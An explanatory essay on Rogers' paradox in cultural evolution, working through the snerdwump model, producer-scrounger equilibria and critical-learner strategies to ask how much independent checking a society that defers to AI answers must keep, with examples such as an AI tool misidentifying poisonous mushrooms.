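# Rogers' paradox and how much independent checking a society that defers to AI must keep

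## Finding out, copying and asking an AI

Rogers' paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and habits pass from person to person and change along the way. It concerns the choice between finding something out yourself and taking the answer from someone else. For example, a walker who finds wild mushrooms can cook a small piece, eat it and wait to see whether she gets ill. She can also eat what her neighbour eats, having seen that the neighbour is healthy, or photograph the mushrooms and ask a chatbot.

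In July 2026 a family of three in Guizhou, in south-west China, asked an AI tool whether some mushrooms were poisonous. It answered "non-toxic", they cooked the mushrooms, and all three were poisoned. 张 and 胡 (2026), in *真相来了丨极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, cite experts who explain that such a tool compares the photograph with labelled photographs of known species, then looks up whether the best match is poisonous. A deadly amanita looks much like an edible white termite mushroom, and the differences (a ring on the stem, a long root below ground) are the sort of detail that a phone photograph misses. People also poison themselves without using AI. Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*, reports that the French health agency ANSES counted 700 mushroom poisonings in under two months. That figure covers mushroom poisonings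 in general, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot was at fault.

The paradox comes from *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. He calls learning directly from the environment *individual learning* and learning from others *social learning*, or, in plainer words, finding out and copying. Rogers also uses food as his example. Rats try unfamiliar foods and avoid whatever made them ill. This habit has let them spread over much of the world, but it occasionally kills one. A rat that copied its diet from an elder would run less risk, but it would never eat anything the elder had not tried.

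Finding out has a cost, written *c*, which may be time, money, effort or danger. Copying, in the strict sense, means taking an answer without testing it, and it usually has a much lower cost. Acting on a chatbot's answer without testing it is also copying, and is called *deference to AI*.

*Checking*, which lies between finding out and copying, means testing a copied answer against the world or against a source. It has its own cost, *c*<sub>v</sub>, normally below the cost of finding out from scratch. Phoning a poison centre is a check that takes the caller little effort, but part of its cost falls on the staff who answer. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people in France, made anxious by a quick AI search on questions such as eating mouldy food, have jammed the poison centres' phone lines since the summer and exhausted the staff.

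### Answers that go out of date

The Guizhou family got a bad answer from the start. A copied answer can also be wrong because the world has changed, even if the person who found it out was right and everyone passed it on faithfully. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes these outdated copies from worse versions of something still true. Rogers' paradox is about the outdated copies.

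A recall of dried morels in France is an example. Shoppers learned of the first recall on 3 November 2026, and by 6 November, after a young woman's death, it covered more batches, according to Allo Docteurs' *Suite au décès d'une jeune femme, de nouveaux lots de champignons rappelés* (2026). Someone who looked up a packet on 4 November could have correctly told a friend that its batch was not on the list. If that batch was added later, the friend who repeated this on 7 November would have been wrong, even though nobody had made a mistake.

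Other facts hardly change. Kameda and Nakanishi point out in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?* that if a member of the tribe died from eating a certain mushroom centuries ago, the story is still useful today. In principle, one accident is enough, and copying works very well from then on. Copying becomes a problem when facts have to be found out repeatedly.

The *rate of change*, written *u*, measures this. It is the probability that a right answer becomes wrong from one generation to the next. A generation is one round of copying, which means parents to offspring in biology and one release of an AI model in Le's model of people and AI. The rate is close to zero for the toxicity of a species and high for a recall list in a bad week.

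Numbers from Le's simulation illustrate the trade-off. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Finding out always succeeds but subtracts *c* = 0.3, while copying subtracts nothing. Each fact changes with probability *u* = 0.05 per generation, so it lasts twenty generations on average. A person who finds out ends up with 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever anybody else does. A person who copies someone who found out one generation ago is right with probability 0.95, and so ends up with 0.95 on average.

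That is a good bargain, but it gets worse with age. An answer that somebody found out *k* generations ago is still right with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*k*</sup>:

| Generations since someone found out | Chance that the copy is still right | Average payoff from copying | Payoff from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.70 |
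| 14 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

If the answer is seven generations old, the copier would have done very slightly better to find out for themselves. After fourteen generations, the answer is more likely wrong than right, though it may look the same as a fresh one.

These values are illustrations, not measurements, and other work on the same problem uses quite different ones. Rogers drew his graph for a far harsher world, in which finding out used up nine-tenths of the benefit and a disturbance occurred in four generations out of five.

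The measure that matters for a population is its *mean payoff*, the average benefit its members get from right answers minus what they spend on learning. If everybody in the example finds out, the mean payoff is 0.7. Biologists instead use *fitness*, an individual's success in surviving and reproducing. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025), for example, a simulated agent with the right behaviour has a 0.93 chance of surviving each time step, and an agent with the wrong behaviour has a 0.85 chance. Survivors pass on their way of learning to the newcomers who replace the dead, so the better way spreads. Payoff can stand in for fitness among people because a similar process happens without anybody dying, as people give up a way of learning that serves them badly and take up one that seems to serve others better.

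### Producers and scroungers

Biologists had already seen this sort of division of labour in flocks of birds. Some house sparrows spend time and effort looking for food, while others join them to eat what they find. Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy (1990) report similar roles in Harris' sparrows, dark-eyed juncos and feral pigeons. They use the standard terms *producer* for a bird that finds food and *scrounger* for one that feeds from patches others have found.

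In a flock full of producers, scroungers do well because they can always join a find without searching for one. So more birds scrounge. But each bird that switches from searching to scrounging leaves fewer finds and more scroungers sharing them, so the return to scrounging falls until a bird does as well by searching as by following. The flock is then at an *equilibrium*, a mix of strategies at which no bird gains by switching, though the flock need not be well fed. The online modelling tutorial *Model 18* notes that the two strategies must have equal payoffs at this point, because otherwise some birds would still gain by switching.

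People who find out are producers of information, and people who copy are scroungers. Unlike the seed that sparrows eat, an answer is still there after a thousand people have copied it, so copiers take nothing directly from those who found out. But the answers they copy tend to be older when fewer people find out. A copier will probably get an answer one or two generations old when many people find out, but when few do, the typical answer has passed through a long chain of other copiers, and the lower rows of the table apply.

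Kameda and Nakanishi describe this as a free-rider problem, because whoever finds something out does all the work, and everyone who can copy it benefits. They tested the idea on 300 students at Hokkaido University with a computer game in which players guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in. The rabbit switched nests in a fifth of the 60 rounds and otherwise stayed put. A correct guess earned 30 yen. In one version of the game, players could pay 15 yen in any round to use a "rabbit-search-machine", which on its own led to the right nest 67% of the time. Some students played alone. Others played in groups of six and saw, for free, what three other members had guessed in the previous round.

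Students who could see others' guesses paid for the search less often than students playing alone, and the gap widened as the game went on. The share of members who paid also became more similar across groups over time, as we would expect if each group was settling towards an equilibrium. An hour-long laboratory game differs greatly from a society, and the players knew that the rabbit moved. Still, it shows that the sparrows' mix of producers and scroungers can emerge among people who are free to change strategy every round, without anyone being born into either role.

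Rogers found that copying can spread through a population because it takes little effort, yet leave the average member no better off than if nobody copied at all. This fits poorly with the common view among researchers, noted by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues in *Machine Culture*, that the ability to create culture and pass it on is the most important single factor in human success.

### An AI system as something to copy

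An AI system looks like another source to copy from, and an unusually attractive one. Developers train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people about what they or others had found out. Collins and colleagues say that such systems have "socially learned" from us. Asking one also takes very little effort, and their simulations treat it as taking none. A person who asks the AI draws on what many people believe, while a person who copies a neighbour gets only that neighbour's beliefs.

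Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the most emphasis on this likeness. They argue that a large model is best thought of as a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an intelligent agent. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. A model condenses text in much the same way that a market price reduces what many buyers and sellers know to one number, losing most of the detail. It therefore tends to be most accurate about what is common in the text and least accurate about what is rare or new. A fact that changed last week is still rare in the text, so the model tends to be least accurate where old answers do the most harm.

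Farrell and colleagues also see a tension between the people who produce information and the systems that distribute it. Each depends on the other ("Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation"), but the distributor profits from getting the information cheaply.

Asking an AI may not be like copying, though, because an AI system may find things out for itself. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term *machine culture* for both culture that machines transmit and culture that they generate. A chatbot that relays what people wrote is transmitting culture, which they call social learning from machines. Their main example of generating culture is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It began by reproducing human games and then improved by playing against itself. One of its moves against Lee was so odd that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it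 at one in 10,000. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and still surpassed its makers. The quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly, partly because players adopted the program's moves and partly because they began to invent new ones.

In Go, the machine was the producer, in the sparrows' terms, and the professionals followed it. Go is a favourable case because its rules never change and a program can learn who won by playing the game out. Self-play can't show whether a packet of morels is on today's recall list, so a person or a program has to check the list. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle find out truths about a changing world, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from doing so. That judgement is now out of date because AI has advanced.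 How much a system copies and how much it finds out for itself now depends on the question it is asked and on what it can look up or test.

If a society takes more and more of its answers from AI, how many of its people must keep finding out for themselves, or at least checking? The answer depends on which of two shares is meant. The *equilibrium share* is the share of people who will find out for themselves when everybody does what gives them the highest payoff. The *best share* is the share that would give the population its highest mean payoff. There is no reason to expect the two to be equal. In the running example, a person who finds out for herself when she could have copied a one-generation-old answer gets 0.7, which is 0.25 less than the 0.95 she would have got on average by copying. She also gets nothing from the next person who copies her.

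## Why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

Rogers was writing during a dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour, including that of humans, by natural selection. Critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. Sociobiologists replied with what the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called the "argument from natural origins". If the habits people pick up from one another tended to lower their chances of surviving and having children, selection would have altered or destroyed the ability to pick them up. People still have that ability, so what they learn from one another must, on the whole, benefit them.

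Rogers set out to refute the strong form of this argument, which holds that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, then culture must be adaptive. By "adaptive" he meant specifically that a population with culture has a higher mean fitness than one without. He conceded that few evolutionists would defend the argument in such a simple form, though he described the belief behind it as widely held.

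The argument appeals to natural selection in general, so it should hold for any species that selection could produce, and a single exception would refute it. Rogers invented one, the snerdwump, whose name he took from the anthropologist Henry Harpending.

### A species that either finds out or copies

Snerdwumps live in a world with two possible states and have two possible behaviours, one suited to each state. A snerdwump with the right behaviour has fitness *w* + *b*, and one with the wrong behaviour has *w* − *b*. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u* and leaves the world equally likely to be in either state. Each snerdwump inherits the habit of either finding out which state the world is in or copying a random member of the previous generation, but not both.

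Finding out always works, but it uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit. A snerdwump that finds out therefore has fitness

*w* + *b*(1 − *c*)

whatever the other snerdwumps are doing. The whole result rests on this.

In the running example *w* is 0 and *b* is 1, which again gives 0.7. The example differs from the snerdwumps' world only in that a wrong answer never becomes right later. Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, reworked the model on that assumption. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, their formula for copiers is the same as Rogers', because a snerdwump's outdated answer is right half the time, so its gains and losses of *b* average to zero.

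### How old is a copied answer?

The copier's payoff is harder to calculate because it depends on whom the copier happens to copy. Let *p* be the share of the population that copies. With probability 1 − *p*, the copied individual learned the answer directly, so the answer is one generation old. With probability *p*, the copied individual is also a copier and got the answer from someone a generation earlier, who may have copied it too. The answer is therefore two generations old with probability *p*(1 − *p*), three with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), and so on.

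As before, an answer that is *k* generations old is still good with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Multiplying the chance of each age by the chance that an answer of that age is still good, and adding up, gives

(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)<sup>3</sup> + …

Each term equals the one before it times *p*(1 − *u*), which makes this a geometric series. Such a series adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier. The copier's fitness is therefore

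*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers also allowed for a small cost of copying, which changes the numbers but not the conclusions. The two formulas here use *c* = 0.3, *u* = 0.05 and free copying. The average age of a copied answer is 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share copying | Average age of a copied answer (generations) | Copier's payoff | Payoff from finding out | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
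| A lone copier | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 88% | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | no limit | 0 | – | 0 |

Copying loses little value at first. When half the population copies, the average answer is only two generations old, and a copier's payoff is just 0.05 lower than a lone copier's. The payoff falls much faster at high rates of copying. As the share of copiers rises from 80% to 95%, the average age of an answer rises from five generations to twenty, and a copier's payoff falls by almost two-fifths.

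### Where the population settles

When everyone finds out for themselves, the mean payoff is 0.70. The first copier gets 0.95, so copying spreads. This helps the population at first, and the mean reaches 0.80 when half of its members copy. But copiers then get 0.90 and the others 0.70, so people keep switching. Each new copier lengthens the chains through which all the other copiers get their answers, but bears little of the resulting loss. The mean peaks while far more people are still finding out for themselves than when switching stops, and then it falls. Switching stops when 88% of people copy, because both ways of learning then give 0.70.

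To get the equilibrium share exactly, write *q* for the share finding out, which is 1 − *p*, and set the two payoffs equal:

1 − *c* = *q*(1 − *u*) / (*u* + *q*(1 − *u*)).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *q* gives

*q* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

In the running example this is 0.035/0.285, or about 12%. The population tends to return to this level after a small change in either direction because, as the Stanford course notes *Does Culture Evolve?* point out, copiers do better than the others when copying is rarer than this and worse when it is more common.

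At equilibrium, about seven-eighths of the population copies instead of finding answers independently, yet the mean payoff is the same as when nobody copied. When everyone found their own answers, everyone was right, but the effort took 0.30 off the mean payoff. At equilibrium that effort takes off less than 0.04, but only 74% of members are right. The loss from wrong answers exactly cancels the saving in effort.

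This result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. At equilibrium, finding out and copying have the same payoff, just as producing and scrounging do for the sparrows. The mean payoff is an average of the two, so it equals both. The payoff from finding out is always 1 − *c*, so the mean must also be 1 − *c*, regardless of how copiers choose their models or how quickly answers decay. Rogers drew his curve from the formula above, but he noted that any curve would give the same result if it falls steadily from above the payoff of finding out to below it.

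For example, suppose copiers get better at choosing whom to copy, so that each person who found out for themselves is twice as likely to serve as a model as each person who copied. With the running numbers, the share finding out for themselves drops from 12% to 6.5%, and the mean payoff stays at 0.70 because more people copy until the improvement is gone. Making it easier to find out does raise the mean payoff. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the mean payoff rises to 0.80 and the share finding out rises to 21%.

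Aoki and Feldman correctly remark that the paradox is "inherent in his derivation", since Rogers finds the equilibrium by setting the two payoffs equal. But this is a weak objection, because any equilibrium of this kind has equal payoffs. Biologists had known since at least the 1930s that selection can fail to raise mean fitness when a trait does worse as it becomes more common, and Rogers didn't think he had discovered a new kind of process. His contribution was to see that the evolution of culture was probably an example of this.

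A simulation in *The forces at hand* (2026) produced the same pattern without having Rogers' equations built in. Each simulated individual inherits a number between 0 and 1 that sets how open it is to learning from others. Within a population, the most open quarter had a mean fitness of 19.93, slightly higher than the least open quarter's 19.69. When openness could evolve, it rose to 0.83 on average, and the population's mean fitness was 19.85. This is practically the same as the 19.81 of a population whose members could not learn from others. When everyone was fully open, so that nobody made an independent guess, mean fitness fell to 16.78.

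### Facts that never change and facts that change fast

According to the formula, the equilibrium share of people who find out for themselves depends heavily on how often facts change. If finding out still lowers the payoff by 0.3 and each fact changes with probability 0.01 per generation, the share is about 2%. It rises to 26% at a probability of 0.10 and 58% at 0.20. At 0.30 it reaches 100% and copying disappears, because even an answer only one generation old is then right at most 70% of the time, so copying does no better than finding out, which yields 0.70. In general, free copying can persist only if *u* is smaller than *c*. The mean payoff is 0.70 in all these cases.

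In a world that never changes, copies never go out of date, so copiers have a fitness of 1 and those who find out for themselves have 0.7, however many people copy. Copying then takes over and mean fitness rises. The tutorial *Model 18* supports this with a simulation of 10,000 agents. With a one-in-ten chance of change per generation, about four-fifths of the population copied and mean fitness stayed close to that of agents who found out for themselves. Without change, nearly everyone copied and mean fitness rose well above that level.

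The long-run mean is 1 at *u* = 0 but back at 0.70 even at *u* = 0.001, where about one person in 430 finds out for themselves. When facts change this slowly, a population takes a long time to reach that lower level. With so few people finding out, the proportion of right answers closes only about a three-hundredth of the gap to its long-run level in each generation, compared with a sixth in the running example. For something like the toxicity of a mushroom species, people could benefit from copying for hundreds of generations before the advantage disappeared.

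Rogers had another reason to be sceptical about slowly changing worlds. Nine-tenths of snerdwumps could copy and still behave in ways that closely fit the world (a correlation of 0.9) only if the world changed just once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. If it changed even more slowly, he expected selection to eliminate learning and favour fixed, inborn behaviour.

### How far the result holds

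Real populations contain people of different ages, whereas the snerdwumps in Rogers' model all live and die together. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) adds ages to the model. The young learn once, either by finding out for themselves or by copying an adult, and keep their answer as they grow older, even if the world changes. The paradox still held, because mean fitness was the same in a population with copiers as in one where everybody found out for themselves, across the fitness penalties and rates of change compared. Unlike in Rogers' model, mean fitness fell as the world became less stable, because an answer that was right when somebody learned it could become wrong during their lifetime.

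Deffner and McElreath also looked at whether old people are better models, since those with bad answers are likelier to have died. In one comparison, 98% of people copied when right answers helped them to survive, and 38% did when right answers only helped them to have more offspring. Where wrong answers killed, nearly everyone eventually got the right answer after a change, although finding out succeeded only half the time. But the population recovered more slowly because so few people were keeping track of the world. Copiers and finders-out still had to do equally well in the long run, so the mean stayed at the level the finders-out achieved. Deffner and McElreath add that there is "nothing inherently paradoxical" about the result, except that it goes against many researchers' intuitions.

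By the same logic, they argue that culture can raise mean fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, a general condition they take from Boyd and Richerson.

Aoki and Feldman's review is more mixed. Of its eleven models, two always produce the paradox, four produce it only for some parameter values, and two avoid it. The question did not come up in the other three. One of the four that sometimes produce it closely resembles the running example. Some people die from their wrong answers before the next generation can copy them, so copiers learn from survivors, who are right more often than average. If *u* is below *c*, as it is here, copying takes over, nobody finds out for themselves, and the mean settles at 1 − *u*, or 0.95.

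This apparently serious exception depends on how the model represents change. In that model, a fraction *u* of the right answers becomes wrong each generation and the rest stay right, so there are always some right answers left to copy. But a change in the world usually makes an answer wrong for everybody at once. When a product recall adds a batch, every older copy of the recall list is wrong about that batch, and choosing among those copies can't correct the error until someone has looked at the new list.

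A better-founded doubt concerns the assumption behind Rogers' formula that the mix of copiers and finders-out shifts far more slowly than the answers do, so that only long-run averages affect it. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, dropped this assumption and let the mix respond in every generation to how well each type had just done. They simulated 200,000 generations for each of many combinations of cost, benefit and rate of change. In many cases mean fitness rose above that of a population in which everyone finds out. The largest rise was about 120%, in runs where a right answer was worth ten times an individual's baseline fitness, but the gain was only a fraction of one per cent where it was worth a tenth of the baseline.

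The gain comes from timing. Just after a change, copiers do badly and more people find out for themselves, just when their work is most useful. Once the new answer has spread, copying is safe and fewer people do so. A population with a fixed mix of copiers and learners puts the same effort into finding out every generation, whether or not anything has changed. Franz and Nunn conclude that Rogers' result remains a good approximation when the world changes often, when right answers add little to baseline fitness, or when finding out reduces fitness very little or very much.

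This matters more for people than for snerdwumps, because a person can change how they learn in an afternoon. Right answers also matter a great deal in the running example, because its baseline is zero. A human population might therefore do somewhat better than 0.70 if its members quickly noticed that their copied answers had stopped working. The gain would probably be smaller if people applied one general habit of copying or finding out to thousands of facts that change at different times. The share of right answers would then hardly change from one generation to the next, and people would have no obvious moment to start finding out for themselves.

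Other departures from Rogers' assumptions can also raise mean fitness. Ladas, Kavadias and Hutchison-Krupat (2023), in *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources*, keep his division between individuals who only copy and individuals who only find out for themselves, but assume that nobody can count on having the time or money to learn in their own way. Even slight uncertainty is enough to make copying raise the mean, and it also increases the share who find out for themselves, although finding out takes more resources. Geography can raise or lower mean fitness. Deffner and McElreath cite a model in which individuals live on a grid and learn from their neighbours. Copying sometimes raises mean fitness there, but it can also spread while lowering it, because copiers do well where they border individuals who find out for themselves.

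### What the snerdwump lacks

Rogers accepted the common view that human culture is adaptive, since it has let people live in places where their primate ancestors could not. He showed that this needs explaining, because natural selection can produce a capacity for copying that does a species no good on average. If copying does benefit humans, the reason must be something that humans have and snerdwumps lack.

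He applied his model to real behaviour but warned readers to treat this part with some scepticism. The supply of different foods may change so fast that tradition is a poor guide, so he expected foragers to learn for themselves what to take and to choose well. That fits a study of the Aché, a foraging people of Paraguay, whose choice of what to hunt and gather matched the predictions of a simple evolutionary model. Hunting techniques are much harder to work out alone and go out of date slowly, so he expected people mostly to copy them. For such behaviours, his model predicts a weak match between what people do and what would serve them best.

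That prediction is hard to believe if taken literally. If working out a technique independently uses up nine-tenths of its value, and techniques change with probability 0.05 per generation, the formulas imply that fewer than one hunter in 150 works one out independently and only about one in ten uses a technique that works. Hunters with so few working techniques would starve, so something must keep their knowledge more accurate than the model predicts.

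Rogers listed four features of his model that might explain why copying leaves the population no better off. Successful snerdwumps, the model's imaginary animals, are no more likely than others to be copied. Snerdwumps don't favour useful behaviours over useless ones when they copy. They don't improve what they copy, so knowledge only decays. And how they learn doesn't depend on how good the available information is.

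The third omission, a large one, is that copying can give people answers they could never have found alone. *Does Culture Evolve?* describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. They ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal Australians process into flour. Without the right preparation, nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and both men seem to have died of the resulting deficiency. A snerdwump in their place could have worked out the recipe at cost *c*. No individual explorer could realistically have done so, because the recipe came from many people's trial and error over generations. When people rely on such knowledge, the payoff from finding out is a poor measure of what they would have without culture.

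The fourth omission is easier to repair because it requires only individuals that can both learn for themselves and copy others. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) describes a game in which players look for the one slot machine that pays well, which changes from time to time. The paradox appeared when each player could only search or only copy, but it went away when players who did not know the good machine could sometimes search and sometimes copy, provided that copying was sufficiently more likely to succeed than searching.

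## Copying first and learning when the copy fails

Letting the same people both search and copy does not remove the paradox on its own. Suppose everyone in the running example chooses at random for each question, finding out 12% of the time and copying 88% of the time. Copied answers are then as old as they were when 12% of people always found out and the rest always copied, so the mean payoff is still 0.70. The players in Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori's slot-machine game did better because they searched or copied only when they did not already know the good machine.

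In *Why does culture increase human adaptability?* (1995), Boyd and Richerson argue that copying lets a population escape Rogers' paradox only if it makes learning for oneself easier or more accurate. Saving copiers the effort of learning is not enough.

One way to do this, which Boyd describes in *Culture*, is to learn for yourself when that is easy and accurate, and to copy the rest of the time. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) describes the 1995 version, in which individuals first try for themselves, judge how clear the evidence is, and copy somebody if it is unclear.

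For example, suppose finding out lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 on half of all occasions and by 0.5 on the other half. The average reduction is still 0.3, but people who find out only when the reduction is 0.1 get 0.9 when they do. Copying spreads until it also yields 0.9, which happens when people find out about 47% of the time. The mean payoff settles at 0.90 instead of 0.70, because nobody finds out any more when it would lower their payoff by 0.5.

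### The critical learner

The best-known escape uses a different signal, the failure of the copy itself. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a third type to Rogers' finders-out and copiers. A *critical learner* proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the answer of a random member of the previous generation.
2. Test it.
3. If it works, keep it.
4. If it fails, find out for yourself at cost *c*, and keep whatever answer you get.

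Ehn and Laland trace the idea to Boyd and Richerson (1996), but the name comes from Enquist and colleagues, who also dropped Rogers' assumption that finding out always succeeds. Write *p*<sub>i</sub> for the chance that it does, and *r* for the share of people with the right answer when everyone is a critical learner. A copy is right if the person copied was right and the world has not changed since, which has probability *r*(1 − *u*). Everyone else relearns and succeeds with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. In the long run *r* must reproduce itself from one generation to the next:

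*r* = *r*(1 − *u*) + [1 − *r*(1 − *u*)] *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = *p*<sub>i</sub> / [1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)].

If the test is free and never wrong, critical learners pay *c* only when the copy was bad, so their mean payoff is

*r* − *c*[1 − *r*(1 − *u*)].

The simulation in *Model 18* applies the cost in this way. The formula in its appendix applies it only when the world has changed. That is too rarely, because people can also copy a wrong answer when the world hasn't changed.

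With the running numbers (*c* = 0.3, *u* = 0.05) the formulas give:

| Chance that finding out succeeds | Share of critical learners who are right | Share who relearn each generation | Critical learners' payoff | Payoff from always finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 98% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 35% | 92% | 13% | 0.88 | 0.05 |

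The top row is the running example. Only 5% of critical learners find out in an average generation, against 12% of people at Rogers' equilibrium, yet everyone is right and the mean is 0.985 instead of 0.70. Critical learners do better with less finding out because they do it only when an answer has just failed. The 5% is an average over time, since everybody relearns a given fact in one generation out of twenty and nobody does in the other nineteen.

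In the lower rows, attempts to find out can fail. When an attempt succeeds only 35% of the time, someone who relies on their own attempts barely benefits on balance. A population of critical learners still gets 0.88, because others can copy each success until the world changes, and only those whose copies fail have to make their own attempts.

Critical learners also do well from the start. A critical learner who appears at Rogers' equilibrium copies a right answer 70% of the time and relearns otherwise, earning a payoff of 0.91 while everybody else gets 0.70. This payoff tends to rise as the strategy spreads, unlike the plain copier's, because every critical learner leaves a tested answer for the next generation to copy. In *Model 18*'s simulation, everybody started out learning for themselves and other types appeared through rare mutations. Critical learners took over almost completely.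 Their fitness dropped to the level of those learning for themselves whenever the world changed, but never below it.

### When the strategy is stable

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, nobody gains by switching to another. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning is stable unless people copy very inaccurately, the world changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning for oneself. Its stability depends little on how often people succeed when they learn for themselves.

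One inequality covers all of these conditions. Let *a* be the chance that a copy is right and *c*<sub>s</sub> the cost of copying. Critical learners then do better than people who always find out as long as

*c*<sub>s</sub> < *a*(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub> + *c*).

In the running example, *a* is 0.95 and finding out always succeeds, so copying can cost up to 0.285, nearly as much as finding out. If finding out succeeds only half the time, the limit rises to 0.72, more than twice the cost of finding out, because a copy is then much more likely to be right than one's own attempt. Inaccurate copying and frequent change both lower *a*, which lowers the limit.

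Stability also requires relearning to succeed often enough to be worthwhile. Suppose it succeeds only 20% of the time. A population in which everyone relearns after a failed copy would get 0.77, but each person who relearns loses 0.3 for a 20% chance of gaining 1. Anyone who keeps the wrong answer instead gets 0.79. More and more people therefore stop relearning, until nobody replaces outdated answers and the mean payoff falls to zero. This free-rider problem is worse than the one in Rogers' model, where at least some people always had a reason to find out for themselves.

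The test has carried no penalty so far, but when Franz and Nunn added critical learners to their simulation, they deducted a tenth of the value of a right answer for every test. Critical learners then became common only where the rate of change and the penalty for finding out were both intermediate. When the world changed very often, people did better to find out for themselves without copying first. When it changed rarely, a test seldom caught an error, and plain copiers took over. The running example is a case of rare change. A plain copier among critical learners is right 95% of the time, so a test gains 0.7 on one occasion in twenty, or 0.035 on average, which is less than the 0.1 deducted for it. Franz and Nunn concluded that such strategies may be less widespread among animals than biologists had assumed. They excluded modern humans from this prediction because human culture builds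 on itself.

### Trying alone first

The *conditional learner*, another strategy from Enquist and colleagues, takes the two steps in the opposite order, first trying to learn alone and copying somebody only if that fails.

This makes no difference to how many people are right, because under either strategy a person ends up wrong only if both the copy and their own attempt fail. The formula for *r* is therefore the same. But conditional learners lose *c* every time, while critical learners lose it only after a bad copy. When a person's own attempt succeeds half the time, 95% of both groups are right, but conditional learners get 0.65 and critical learners 0.92. When it always succeeds, conditional learners never copy and are back at 0.70.

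Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, derived a condition for whether it is better to copy first or learn first. If all wrong answers are equally worthless, the better first step is the one with the lower ratio of fitness lost to chance of success. If copying doesn't reduce fitness, copying first is always better.

They then placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a square grid, where each could copy from eight neighbours. Plain copying could spread there while lowering mean fitness, and in runs where the population could shrink, it sometimes drove the population extinct. This happened because offspring settled beside their parents, which left large areas full of copiers with nobody nearby learning independently. Copying from neighbours did not cause this harm when offspring could settle anywhere.

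Critical learners did well copying neighbours as long as the same answer was right everywhere, and plain copiers never rose above the low numbers that mutation supplied. The results changed when conditions varied from place to place. Neighbours then faced the same conditions only about 44% of the time, so many copied answers were wrong for the person who copied them, and critical learners often lost fitness to both copying and finding out for themselves. Conditional learners did better over much of the range, and critical learners dominated only where finding out reduced fitness roughly ten times as much as copying.

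Under the simple rule, that switch would have come at a much lower cost, only slightly above the cost of copying. It came at a higher cost mainly because nearly right answers had some value in these simulations. A conditional learner whose own attempt fails gets a neighbour's answer, which is often nearly right, while a critical learner whose attempt fails must keep a random answer, even if it is worse than the copy they rejected.

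For the same reason, plain copying sometimes beat both strategies. This happened when finding the answer independently took a lot of effort and there were only ten possible conditions instead of a thousand, so no answer could be very far off. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as possible examples. It's hard to invent a pleasing pattern, but almost any pattern that other people have kept using will do.

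### When answers can always be improved

A copied answer may also work, but not as well as it could. A rock makes a crude axe. Sharpening it, drilling a hole and fitting a handle each make it better but harder to copy. Ehn and Laland modelled answers of this kind as a series of steps, each adding the same benefit. A mix of people who only copied and people who only worked answers out for themselves produced Rogers' paradox in this model too.

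Critical learning ran into a new difficulty because learners need a standard for judging whether a copy is good enough. If each further improvement is worth as much as the last and takes no more effort, learners never have a reason to stop, so selection keeps raising the standard until every copy fails it. Learners then skip the test and always improve what they copy. Ehn and Laland call these learners *individual refiners*, but consider diminishing returns more realistic. In that case, it makes sense to check whether a further improvement is worth the effort.

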